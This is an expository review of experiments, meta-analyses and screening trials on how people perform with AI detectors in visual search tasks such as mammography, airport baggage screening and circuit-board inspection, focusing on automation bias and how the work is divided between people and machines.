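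The statement was also less transparent than it sounds, because it gave the detector's hit rate but left out its false marks. With the "83%" detector, each person saw 58 boxes, only ten of which surrounded a cancer. Anyone who read the figure as the chance that a box was right would have been badly misled. A fairer test would give both figures, for instance that the detector marks ten cancers in 12 and that about one box in six is right. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against telling people about a detector's errors, but good evidence that a single accuracy figure doesn't help them.

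### Warnings

Researchers at Warwick found that a mild warning that a detector can make people miss cancers had no measurable effect. They then tried stronger messages on two further sets of 40 students. Half of each set read that the boxes were often wrong and should be ignored, while the other half read that the boxes were accurate and should be used.

When half of the pictures contained a cancer, the warned students missed fewer cancers in pictures with a misplaced box and raised fewer false alarms in pictures that had a box but no cancer. When only 10% did, which is more realistic, warnings still reduced false alarms but no longer reduced misses, the more dangerous error.

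The warned students still found more of the correctly marked cancers than of the others, so people evidently can't ignore a red box just because they are told to. Every group read one of the two messages, so some of the difference between the groups may come from the encouragement given to the other students. The practical use of the result is also unclear, since few employers would install a detector and then tell staff not to use it.

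### Wording, grades and softer marks

In the Warwick experiments with written verdicts, the message was either definite ("Cancer Present") or hedged ("Cancer Likely"). It appeared either on suspicious pictures only or on every picture, with a matching negative message on the unsuspicious ones. Students missed the fewest cancers when the definite message appeared on suspicious pictures only. False alarms did not differ between the four combinations.

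Students missed more cancers overall when every picture had a verdict, and the gap between positive and negative verdicts was also larger. The negative messages seem to have caused the extra misses, apparently because "absent" discourages searching more than no message does. If this holds for real detectors, checkpoints should be wary of putting a green "Safe" on every bag that a screener still has to search.

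The evidence on hedging is less consistent. d′ was higher with "present" than with "likely", and Zhou's graded alarm also did badly when the detector was good, although in theory a graded verdict should do better than a yes or no. The Warwick researchers could not explain one of their results. When "likely" appeared only on suspicious pictures, students missed more cancers in pictures with the message than in pictures without it.

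Cunningham, Drew and Wolfe (2017) found that volunteers searching artificial displays generally did better when the marks varied in strength with the detector's evidence than when the marks were all alike. This is the main reason to try graded highlighting instead of boxes, but the evidence is weak because the displays were made of coloured noise and the volunteers had no expertise in any real search. Words such as "Possible safe" may also be harder to use than a faint or strong colour. On present evidence, a designer could defend either boxes or graded highlighting and should test both on the actual task.

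### Tired operators

Detectors don't tire, so they might be most useful to tired people. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, tested 36 military personnel formally trained to find threats on the sea floor. The participants stayed awake for about 24 hours and searched sonar images in four sessions, at seven in the morning, in the evening, after midnight and at seven the next morning. A detector circled suspected threats in three of the sessions. The session without it was always one of the first two, when people were alert.

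The detector made no measurable difference during the alert sessions. The hit rate was 79.4% with it and 78.7% without, and false alarms were about equal. Each session contained only five targets of the main type, so a gain of several percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed. The operators rejected about 22% of the detector's correct marks and accepted about 27% of its wrong ones, so they could have made much better use of it.

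After a night without sleep, the operators' hit rate with the detector was still 78.3%, although they finished in 73 minutes on average instead of 103. No one searched without the detector while tired, so the hit rate might have been just as high without it.

However, the operators' confidence ratings became worse at separating correct reports from false alarms. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their score fell from 0.75 when they were alert to 0.70 in the last session. In that session, they gave their false alarms higher ratings than before. In real missions, the navy uses such ratings to help decide what to send to check or destroy an object, so misplaced confidence matters even if the hit rate doesn't change. Smith and colleagues withheld the detector's own hit and false-alarm rates for security reasons, so readers can't tell whether the operators improved on it.

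### Students, scripted errors and frequent targets

Apart from the soldiers and Smith's operators, nearly all these searchers were students or online volunteers. The Warwick cancers were easy to recognise, so a red box helped mostly by showing where to look. If a radiologist has already noticed and dismissed a lesion, a box helps only if it changes the radiologist's mind, and the experiments provide little evidence of how often it would. The students in one of the warning experiments also spent less than two seconds on each mammogram, which is very short by clinical standards.

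The detector's errors in the Warwick experiments were scripted. The false boxes were in random places, and the cancers without a box were no fainter than the rest. Real detectors put false marks on tissue that looks suspicious and tend to miss targets that are hard to see. Scripted errors are therefore easier for a volunteer to correct than a real detector's errors are for a professional. The design leaves out most of the overlap between human and machine errors, so the experiments probably overstate how many of a detector's errors an attentive person can correct.

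Targets were also far more common in these experiments than weapons are at a real checkpoint. At 30% prevalence, 27 of every 34 alarms from Zhou's best detector were correct, so it made sense to believe them. At a checkpoint, nearly all of its alarms would be false, and screeners might stop believing them within a day. Or they might keep trusting the detector when it raised no alarm, because it would nearly always be right, and search those bags less carefully. Drew and colleagues found that wrong marks did more harm when targets were rare, which is a reason to worry about the second possibility, but even their rare targets appeared in 10% of displays.

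Professional training does not remove automation bias. In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Hall (2026) reports that radiologists working without an AI system had a 32% higher hit rate on the cancers it had missed than radiologists who used it.

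## Experiments with working screeners, radiologists and factory inspectors

The figure in Hall's report comes from ten readers in the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, had them read the same 60 cases twice while a camera tracked their eyes. The readers worked first without AI and then, six weeks later, with commercial software that outlined suspicious regions, scored each from 0 to 100, and displayed every region that scored 10 or more.

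The researchers chose cases that the software would often get wrong. It marked 26 of the 40 cancers and 14 of the 20 healthy cases. On the 14 cancers that it missed, the readers' median hit rate was 71% without the software and 39% with it. (Hall's 32% is the difference in percentage points.) The errors of readers working alone were therefore far from identical to the software's, so they could catch cancers that it missed, but they lost nearly half of that advantage when they could see its output. An independent second reading, which hides the output, would have kept it.

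On healthy cases that the software wrongly marked, readers' false-alarm rate fell from 79% to 61%, although automation bias should have raised it. Readers may have taken the software's low scores as reassurance. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one such case, in which the software marked three regions with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers reported something suspicious there without the software, but only two did with it.

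The fixed order of the readings could also explain why hits and false alarms both fell, since readers may have become more cautious about reporting cancer by the second round. Hall reports that correct marks did not change how readers moved their eyes, which suggests that the software caused at least some of the drop. A control group that read the cases twice without AI would have shown whether a second reading alone lowered both.

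Eye movements changed little. On the cancers the software missed, readers made 0.44 fixations a second with the software and 0.47 without it. On the healthy cases it wrongly marked, each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds with the software and 0.56 without it. The researchers interpret the lower fixation rate as reduced search effort, but a 6% drop seems too small to explain why the hit rate fell by almost half. Readers probably looked at many of these cancers but did not report them because the software had not marked them.

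The case mix also makes the software look much worse than a working product. It marked 65% of the cancers and 70% of the healthy cases, so its marks were no help in telling which women had cancer. If a product in use missed 10% of cancers, a loss of 32 points on those would lower the overall hit rate by 3.2 points, which a gain of 3.6 points on the other 90% would offset. The size of the loss is also uncertain, because it comes from ten readers and the 14 cancers the software missed.

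In an earlier eye-tracking experiment, radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI support, according to RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025). Technology Networks' *AI Support Improves Accuracy in Breast Cancer Screening* reports that 12 radiologists read 150 cases, half with cancer. With the software, they looked longer at the lesions and examined less of the rest of the breast. That helps when the software has marked the cancer but could hurt when it hasn't, so the two experiments are compatible. Software doesn't always narrow the search, though. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study with chest X-rays, boxes led readers to find lesions sooner but spend longer on each image.

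### What experience protects against

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that compared radiologists with different amounts of experience. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms while seeing suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product, which the researchers had simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

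| Radiologists | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps overstate the harm, because the correct suggestions presumably raised the figures in the middle column. Still, even the very experienced radiologists, who resisted wrong suggestions much better than the others, were wrong more than half the time when given one.

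Experience gave more protection against false AI marks in a search for cerebral aneurysms, bulges in the arteries of the brain. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged 20 scans with and without AI. Where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 23% of readings, compared with 63% without AI. For moderately experienced readers, the figures were 47% and 60%. Very experienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable either way, though with only 30 readings per group, a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

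An expert can inspect a false mark and recognise a harmless bend or branch in an artery, but when the software misses something, there is no mark to inspect. This would explain why Taib's experienced readers coped well with false marks and badly with cancers the software missed. It also suggests that training people to question a detector's marks won't do much to help them find what it misses.

Less experienced people also often gain more from a detector. Hättenschwiler and colleagues found that an automated aid helped screeners with less than a year in the job detect more assembled bombs and bare explosives, while experienced screeners improved only on bare explosives. Brancato, Magni and colleagues (2025), in *AI-supported approaches for mammography single and double reading*, found that AI helped the weaker radiologists most. An employer who gives a detector only to beginners is therefore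 giving it to the people its correct answers help most, who are also the most easily misled by its errors.

### Do heat maps help?

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 experiment led by Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan. Six breast radiologists each read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. They read them first alone, then with an AI's rating of how suspicious each mammogram looked, and finally with the rating and a heat map, which colours the parts of the image that most influenced the AI's answer. The researchers had moved 30% of the ratings up or down by one step without telling the radiologists.

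When the altered rating appeared before the radiologists had decided, they followed it in 36.1% of cases. When it appeared afterwards, they abandoned a correct first answer for it in 33.9%. Heat maps cut these rates to 17.8% and 17.2%. The least experienced pair followed the rating in 41.7% of cases without heat maps and 20% with them. The most experienced pair followed it in 30% of cases without heat maps and still did so in about one in six with them.

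Deciding first made little difference here, although the two measures aren't quite equivalent. In a later article, *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane calls forming one's own reading first the easiest protection available. His own experiment gives that advice little support, and the laboratory evidence on when to show a detector's marks is mixed.

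There are also reasons to doubt the size of the heat maps' effect. The radiologists saw them in the last session, after reading every mammogram twice. Some of the errors would have happened without any advice, since unaided readers were wrong on about 14% of the unaltered cases. The researchers had also altered the ratings, so if the heat maps still showed the software's original analysis, they could contradict a false rating and reveal that it was wrong. When software makes a real mistake, the heat map instead shows whatever misled it.

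An older pair of experiments used the software's own mistakes and had mixed results. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, tested 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland in 2021. Each worker compared 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective, with a picture of a faultless board. All the workers saw a quality score from 0 to 100, and about half also saw a heat map of suspected defects.

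| | Defects found | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Workers with score only | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Workers with score and heat map | 93.0% | 96.3% |
| Software alone | 92.9% | 95.6% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the share of faultless boards correctly passed. Workers who saw only the score did worse than the software, so their team gain was negative. Workers who also saw heat maps matched the software as a group, and 73% of them did slightly better than it. They took no longer than the others, at about five seconds a board.

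Workers with heat maps overruled 96.9% of the software's wrong answers, compared with 86.4% for workers with only the score. But the published rates imply that the software was wrong on only five of the 200 boards, two with defects and three without, so the experiment provides much more evidence about accepting correct advice than about catching errors. Workers with only the score wrongly overruled 6.5% of the software's correct answers, compared with 1.4% for those with heat maps.

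The workers may not have needed an explanation. The score gave no location, so the heat map may have helped just by showing where to look, as a red box would. Untrained online volunteers gained 6.3 points of balanced accuracy from the same heat maps, nearly as much as the workers' 7.7, which supports this reading.

Senoner and colleagues also tested 113 American radiologists on 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed lung lesions. All the radiologists saw the software's answers, and one group also saw heat maps. Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, against 71.4% for the software alone. Heat maps reduced false alarms from about 32% of the clear X-rays to 23%. But radiologists with heat maps overruled 50.8% of the software's wrong answers, compared with 57.7% for those without. The maps seem to have made the radiologists agree with the software more, whether it was right or wrong.

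A factory worker can compare a highlighted spot with the same spot on the faultless board, but a radiologist has no such reference for a patient's lungs. That may be why heat maps exposed the software's errors in the factory and not on the X-rays, though seven lesions are too few to be confident. Nobody seems to have directly replicated the factory experiment. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) uses a similar circuit-board heat map but measures how well people think they understand it and how much they trust it, not how many defects they find.

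### Screeners who dismiss true alarms

Airport screeners also overrule correct advice, far more often than the Siemens workers did. In *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020) gave 122 screeners a simulated detector that put red frames round possible explosives. They compared three versions: one typical of machines then in use, one with a stricter threshold, and one active for only a quarter of the bags. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021) gives the rates.

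| Detector | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that were real | Share of alarms screeners accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Stricter threshold | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| Active for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

The last two columns nearly match, as they would if screeners accepted every real alarm and no false one, or if they accepted alarms at random in proportion to how often they were real. Screeners accepted real alarms more often than false ones, so they were not choosing at random. They also dismissed most of the typical detector's false alarms, which kept the final false-alarm rate about the same with all three detectors.

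Bare explosives lack the wires and detonator of a complete bomb and often look like a harmless organic lump. With the typical detector, screeners dismissed about half of the true alarms on these, so they found fewer than the detector did alone. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, in which people start to ignore real alarms after many false ones. Screeners did much better with complete bombs, finding between 79% and 88% of them, even with the detector that flagged only 21%.

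Complete bombs were also hard to recognise in a later experiment by Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, who hid them in laptops and other electronic devices (*Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, 2022). The 98 screeners analysed were in three groups. One saw the devices in separate trays without a detector, one saw them in separate trays with a detector, and one saw them inside packed bags with a detector. The detector flagged 75% of the bombs and raised false alarms on 9% of the images without bombs. The table shows the results for the two groups with the detector. Its third and last rows are calculated from the published rates.

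| | Devices in trays | Devices in bags |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms that screeners accepted | 58% | 46% |
| Unflagged bombs that screeners found | 40% | 18% |
| All bombs found by screeners with the detector | 54% | 39% |
| All bombs found by the detector alone | 75% | 75% |
| All bombs found if every alarm led to a search | 85% | 80% |

Part of the shortfall in the third row comes from a stricter criterion, because screeners raised false alarms on only about 3% of the harmless bags. But a detector with the same d′ and the same false-alarm rate would still find more than half of the bombs, so the screeners' judgement made the result worse, at least for bombs.

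Huegli and colleagues blame over-reliance on the detector for the unflagged bombs that screeners missed, but this is harder to show. Screeners without a detector found fewer bombs in trays than the aided group, so they too missed roughly half or more. Nobody searched the packed bags without a detector, so there is no comparison for those. Many of the unflagged bombs may have been too hard to see.

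People add a great deal when the targets are easier. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025), 99 screeners used a detector that again flagged 75% of the bombs, but these were not hidden in electronics. The screeners found between 90% and 93% of them. Excluding seven people with unusually low detection rates raised the result slightly, but cannot explain the gap between 39% and 90%. People can correct the machine when they are able to recognise the target, but otherwise they often overrule it when it is right.

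The same experiment showed that false alarms from an explosives detector can make screeners worse at finding things it isn't designed to detect. Some red frames surrounded a harmless object in a bag that also held a gun or a knife elsewhere. Screeners who saw such frames found about eight percentage points fewer knives than screeners whose false alarms all fell on harmless bags. The effect on guns, which are easier to see, was less clear.

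In all three experiments, the researchers recommend either sending flagged bags to a physical search automatically or telling screeners to send them. Screeners would still inspect the images for weapons and for bombs that did not set off an alarm. This is close to a second reading under the "either" rule, except that the screener sees the frames. In the 2022 experiment, this procedure would have raised the false-alarm rate to about 12% for packed bags and 17% for trays. CASRA considers it feasible to search 5% of bags without extra staff, so the recommendation depends on scanners with fewer false alarms, such as those based on computed tomography.

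In the 2022 experiment, screeners' answers to a trust questionnaire had no significant correlation with how often they accepted the detector's alarms or relied on it when it gave no alarm. Asking screeners whether they trust the detector would therefore not show who ignores it.

### On test and on shift

Professionals in these experiments knew that researchers were recording their answers, and many were more likely to see a target in an hour than in a week of normal work. Two-thirds of Taib's cases had cancer, as did half of Pesapane's. Defects appeared on 14% of the Siemens boards. People demand less evidence before reporting a target when targets are common, so these hit rates are probably higher than they would be at work. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* points out that a clearing filter could shift radiologists' criterion similarly, because it raises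 the share of cancers among the cases they still read.

Alarms are also less likely to be true when targets are rare. According to CASRA, explosives appear in 1% to 2% of the images that screeners see at work, nearly all of them planted pictures or covert tests. At that rate, only 4% to 8% of the typical detector's alarms would be true, compared with 30% in the experiment. Screeners dismissed half of the true alarms on bare explosives even at 30%, so they might dismiss more at work.

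A blank result, by contrast, can be more reliable in a clinic than in an experiment. If Taib's software displayed nothing on the cancers it missed, 14 of the 20 cases with blank results had cancer, and readers would have done well to treat a blank as a warning. In a clinic with four cancers per 1,000 women and software that misses 10% of cancers and clears 90% of healthy women, only about one blank result in 2,200 would be a cancer. A reader there would have good reason to relax when the software displayed nothing, but an experiment with 60 cases can't reproduce the months of correct blank results that would teach readers to do so. Taib's readers had little previous experience with AI, so they had not yet formed that habit.

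*Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) found that workers judging images relied less on an AI's recommendations when they were under evaluation. To match the evaluated workers' behaviour, the researchers had to overrule 14% of the recommendations that other workers had accepted. If radiologists react in the same way, experiments understate how often they follow software at work. False alarms in an experiment also have almost no consequences for the participant, because nobody recalls a patient or empties a suitcase based on the participant's answer.

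People on shift can also choose when to use the software, while participants in an experiment have to use it as instructed. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that some radiologists in German breast screening used the AI viewer to read the cases the AI had tagged "normal", then switched to other software for the rest.

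## Reviews that pool many experiments

Siemens workers with heat maps did as well as the software they used, while airport screeners found far fewer hidden bombs than their detector would have found alone. An experiment with ten readers, or six students per group, is too small to show whether such differences come from the task, the people or chance. A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments, which reduces the role of chance and lets researchers compare kinds of task. But it has to convert every result to a common scale, which discards much of the information an airport or hospital would want.

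The usual scale for effect size is Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation across participants. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If people's accuracy on a task has a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 4 points.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It included only experiments that reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Many experiments had several conditions or measures, so the review covered 370 effect sizes.

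People with AI did better than people alone, with a g of 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, with a g of −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07). In the example with a standard deviation of 8 points, that is a gain of about 5 points over people alone and a loss of about 2 against the better partner. The gain over people alone may be too high, because smaller experiments tended to show larger gains, which can happen when some results go unpublished. Vaccaro and colleagues found no such pattern in the comparison with the better partner.

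| Effect sizes included | Number | Team gain (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decisions | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating content | 34 | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| AI better than people | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| People better than AI | 121 | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.65 |
| Image tasks | 164 | 0.07 | −0.22 to 0.36 |

Decision tasks involve choosing from a set of options or giving a number, and they include every task in visual search. Creation tasks are open-ended work such as writing. The effect of combining people and AI differs significantly between the two kinds of task, but the gain for creation tasks is not itself statistically significant, so the data don't establish that people and AI together do better on such work than the better of the two alone.

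The largest contrast is between tasks that people did better than the AI and tasks that the AI did better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate it with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, who used the same set-up for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. In naming birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI.

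Part of the contrast would appear even without that skill. In the data that Berger and colleagues pooled, people took 34% of the correct advice that contradicted them and 20% of the incorrect advice. Someone who took advice at these rates in both of Cabrera's tasks, and whose errors were unrelated to the AI's, would score about 63% on the hotel reviews, 10 points below the AI, and about 81% on the birds, the same as alone. Keeping one's own answer lowers accuracy much more when the AI is more accurate than the person. These rates can't explain the 90% on birds, so the participants there must have known something about when to accept advice, or made quite different errors from the AI's.

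Either way, the pattern counts against having AI advise people in visual search. As detectors improve, they will outperform people on more tasks, and those are the tasks where advice loses the most.

### How much of it was visual search

Vaccaro and colleagues did not record how many tasks involved searching for a target. They sorted tasks by type of data, and 164 of the 370 effect sizes came from images and eight from video. Some of these came from tasks like naming birds, where the object is in plain view, so the number from real searches must be well under half. A separate average for searches cannot be calculated from the published categories.

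For image tasks as a group, the average team gain was close to zero, and its interval runs from a modest loss to a modest gain. People with AI beat people alone by 0.84, a larger difference than in the whole collection. The overall loss is therefore a poor estimate for image tasks, but the image results don't show a reliable gain either.

Some of the models were also old. Deep learning, the method behind modern detectors, accounts for 198 of the effect sizes, with an average team gain of −0.02. Simpler statistical models account for 107, with an average of −0.59. In the other 65, the researchers simulated the AI. Results also improved over time, from −0.56 for experiments published in 2020 to 0.11 for those from the first half of 2023. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the experiments from 2022 and 2023 show no overall effect. Image tasks, deep learning and later dates presumably tend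 to go together, so it is hard to tell which of them matters.

### What an average hides

The experiments differed so much that the average describes few of them. The combination outperformed the better partner in 140 (44%) of the 315 effect sizes for decision accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that about 98% of the variation between results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance. A manager can't predict from the average of −0.23 alone whether a particular checkpoint will gain or lose from the combination.

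The pooled score also usually counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, a referee objected that people stay involved in dangerous decisions because of rare, serious errors, which average performance doesn't capture. Suppose a detector alone makes 20 errors in 1,000 bags, including one missed bomb, while a screener using it makes 40 errors, all needless searches. The team gain in accuracy is negative, but almost any airport would keep the screener.

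Vaccaro and colleagues accepted the point and added a passage recommending measures that account for the consequences of each kind of error. But the objection shows only that people could be worth keeping for the rare errors, not that they catch them. Taib's radiologists found fewer of the cancers their software had missed once they could see its output, which is a reason not to assume that people will.

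### The same result with newer AI

In October 2026 the same researchers published a successor that covers generative AI, such as chatbots that produce text or images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, report 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61), and again did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduces that loss to 0.20. Only 54 of the 451 experiments measured the AI alone, so the estimate of the loss comes from a small and perhaps unrepresentative part of the collection.

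The newer result is mostly indirect evidence about visual search, because the analysis covers only generative AI and leaves out conventional detectors, such as those that mark guns in X-ray images. It does suggest that more capable AI hasn't by itself made advice work better.

AI agents did nearly all of the reviewing, from searching for papers to extracting the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage. An agent built on another company's model checked further samples and found no wrong averages or sample sizes, but the researchers acknowledge that models from different companies may still make similar errors.

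### Advice or independent answers

Berger and colleagues tested their alternative to AI advice, in which a second person breaks the tie when the first person and the AI disagree. They used ten existing data sets with over 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. Four of the sets are medical, and the others include deepfake videos, news headlines and predictions of rearrest. The researchers simulated the rule with recorded answers. For each case, they paired the answers of people who had worked without AI, applied the rule, and compared the result with the answers of people who had seen the AI's advice.

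It was more accurate than advice in all ten data sets, by 4.45 percentage points on average (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). Its hit rate was higher in all ten, and its false-alarm rate was lower in five. The table gives the results for images and video.

| Task | Gain over advice, in points | 95% interval | Cases needing a second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer, 109 dermatologists | 3.3 | 1.0 to 5.7 | 33% |
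| Skin cancer, 20 dermatologists | 4.7 | −3.3 to 12.1 | 35% |
| Bowel lesions, 10 experts | 2.2 | 0.9 to 3.5 | 20% |
| Bowel lesions, 11 non-experts | 1.1 | −0.1 to 2.5 | 25% |
| Deepfake videos | 4.6 | 1.1 to 7.8 | 42% |

None of these tasks required much searching. The skin images each showed one lesion, and in the bowel videos a green box marked the lesion even for doctors working without advice. The doctors had to classify what they saw, so the results provide little evidence about targets that people never look at.

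The comparison also favours the tie-break rule because the rule uses more labour. It would be fairer to compare it with advice plus a second opinion on disputed cases. The rule did worse than advice when the tie-breaker came from the least accurate third of participants.

One argument for having people judge without seeing the AI's advice is that the advice makes their errors more like the AI's, so each catches fewer of the other's errors. Berger and colleagues' estimates support this. Advice raised people's accuracy by about 5.5 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 5.3 points when the AI was wrong.

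The tie-break rule's advantage came instead from disputes in which the AI was right and advised people rejected its answer. Tie-breakers, who hadn't seen the AI's answer, agreed with it in 71% of the disputes in which it was right, about twice the rate at which advised people adopted it. When the AI was wrong, the rule did about 12 points worse than advice. Advised people kept their own correct answer in 80% of those disputes, while tie-breakers sided with the first person in only 47%.

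The 47% is also evidence that people and the AI make overlapping errors. The first person had been right in those disputes, so the cases weren't impossible for people, yet more than half of the tie-breakers made the same mistake as the AI. The rule therefore works well when the AI is usually right, as it was in 77% of these cases, but protects poorly against the kinds of mistakes the AI tends to make.

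### One label, different arrangements

Pooling assumes that the experiments measured roughly the same thing. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, checked this by reading in full 86 papers on human-AI teams and related work. In 27, the "team" was one person and an AI. In 23, several people worked with one another around an AI, and the rest included workplace procedures, clinics and literature reviews. Of the 74 papers whose titles and abstracts suggested direct evidence, 36 did not provide it.

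Two medical experiments show the difference between advising one person and working with a team. In one, which is also among Berger and colleagues' data sets, individual doctors judged videos of bowel lesions with advice from an AI. In the other, doctors and nurses in a simulated intensive care unit worked in groups of four with an AI agent. Averaging the two results would not describe how advice affects one doctor or how four people coordinate with an AI agent.

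Only 20 of the 86 papers specified who could see the AI's output. Without that detail, a reviewer can't tell whether an experiment tested the AI as an adviser or as an independent second reader. Shi and colleagues chose the papers to cover varied arrangements, so the counts don't give rates for the whole field.

They also had two AI models label the papers from titles, abstracts and similar information. In four runs, the models agreed unanimously on whether 53 papers were direct evidence, but 17 of those labels differed from the result of reading the papers in full. The models had abstracts for fewer than half of the papers, which made the task harder than usual. Still, these differences are a reason for caution about *AutoAnalysis*, whose agents read papers in full only after a first selection by title and abstract, so a paper wrongly rejected at that stage stays out.

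### How far the poor average reaches

Defenders of human-AI teams can reply that these experiments give teams little chance to do well. Participants often practise briefly, use the AI for an hour and lose nothing by being wrong. In the hotel-review experiment that Berger and colleagues reused, volunteers recruited online judged 20 reviews each after one training session, whereas a screener may use the same detector for years.

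This criticism of the size of the average is fair, but practice and real responsibility don't reliably solve the problem. Working screeners dismissed about half of the true alarms on bare explosives, and the 2024 meta-analysis found no significant difference between experts and other participants. However, *AutoAnalysis* found that people recruited through online work platforms gained less from AI than others did, so the choice of participants may matter more with newer systems.

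The 2024 meta-analysis provides little evidence about dividing work between people and AI in advance. In more than 95% of its systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments, with four effect sizes between them, divided the work beforehand. Their average team gain was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is compatible with a large gain or a moderate loss.

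In one of the three, by Hemmer and colleagues, an AI classified the images it was predicted to classify better than a person and left the rest to people. Together they were right 84% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI alone and 67% for people alone. In another, people who edited an AI's summaries produced worse summaries than people who wrote their own, so dividing the work does not always help.

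*AutoAnalysis* found better results where people and AI divided the work, but those experiments may have differed from the others in other ways. The pooled evidence counts against leaving the final decision to a person who sees a more accurate machine's answer, at least where all errors matter equally. Automated filters that clear cases and independent second readings have barely been tested in the pooled experiments, and some mixed arrangements in breast-screening trials have done better than people alone.

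## Trials and population programmes in breast screening

Breast screening is the best-tested of these search tasks. Programmes examine so many women that a large trial includes hundreds of cancers, even though fewer than one woman in 100 has one. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram, which sets a high standard for new software. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite a pooled estimate that the second reader finds an additional 0.44 cancers per 1,000 women.

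Misses also come to light more often than they do at an airport, through interval cancers. These are breast cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years of the last scheduled one. *Mammographic classification of interval breast cancers and artificial intelligence performance* reviews the earlier mammograms of 148 women with such cancers. It attributes 17% of the cancers to reading errors, and another 26% had shown faint signs that a radiologist could have acted on, but 24% were invisible on the mammogram. AI software flagged 90% of the mammograms with reading errors, so it could prevent some interval cancers but far from all.

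Experience with an older generation of software is a good reason to wait for trials. Lång and colleagues describe a study in which detection of in situ cancers, which have not spread beyond the duct where they began, rose by 34% after clinics installed such software. The rise could have been due to chance, and detection of invasive cancers did not rise. The software also increased false alarms and costs.

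### A randomised trial in Sweden

As of January 2026, MASAI was the only randomised trial of AI in mammography screening to have reported results, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. It ran at four Swedish screening sites in 2021 and 2022.

A computer assigned each woman's mammogram at random to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read it without AI. The second could see the first's decision, as is normal in that region, so the second reading was not fully independent. In the other group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring up to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The program also marked suspicious spots on mammograms scoring 8 or higher, which the radiologists saw only after looking at the images without the marks. Before each session,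 radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's images they would read.

The radiologists always saw the score. Lång and colleagues wanted it to make them more cautious about recalling women for more tests when the score was low, and more willing to recall them when it was high. MASAI therefore combined advice with a labour-saving rule, and its results can't show how much each contributed.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported the final results of a trial that randomised 105,934 women and excluded 19 of them. The cancer counts in the table are calculated from the rates in that paper and the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

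| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | about 338 | about 262 |
| Interval cancers | about 82 | about 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Hit rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

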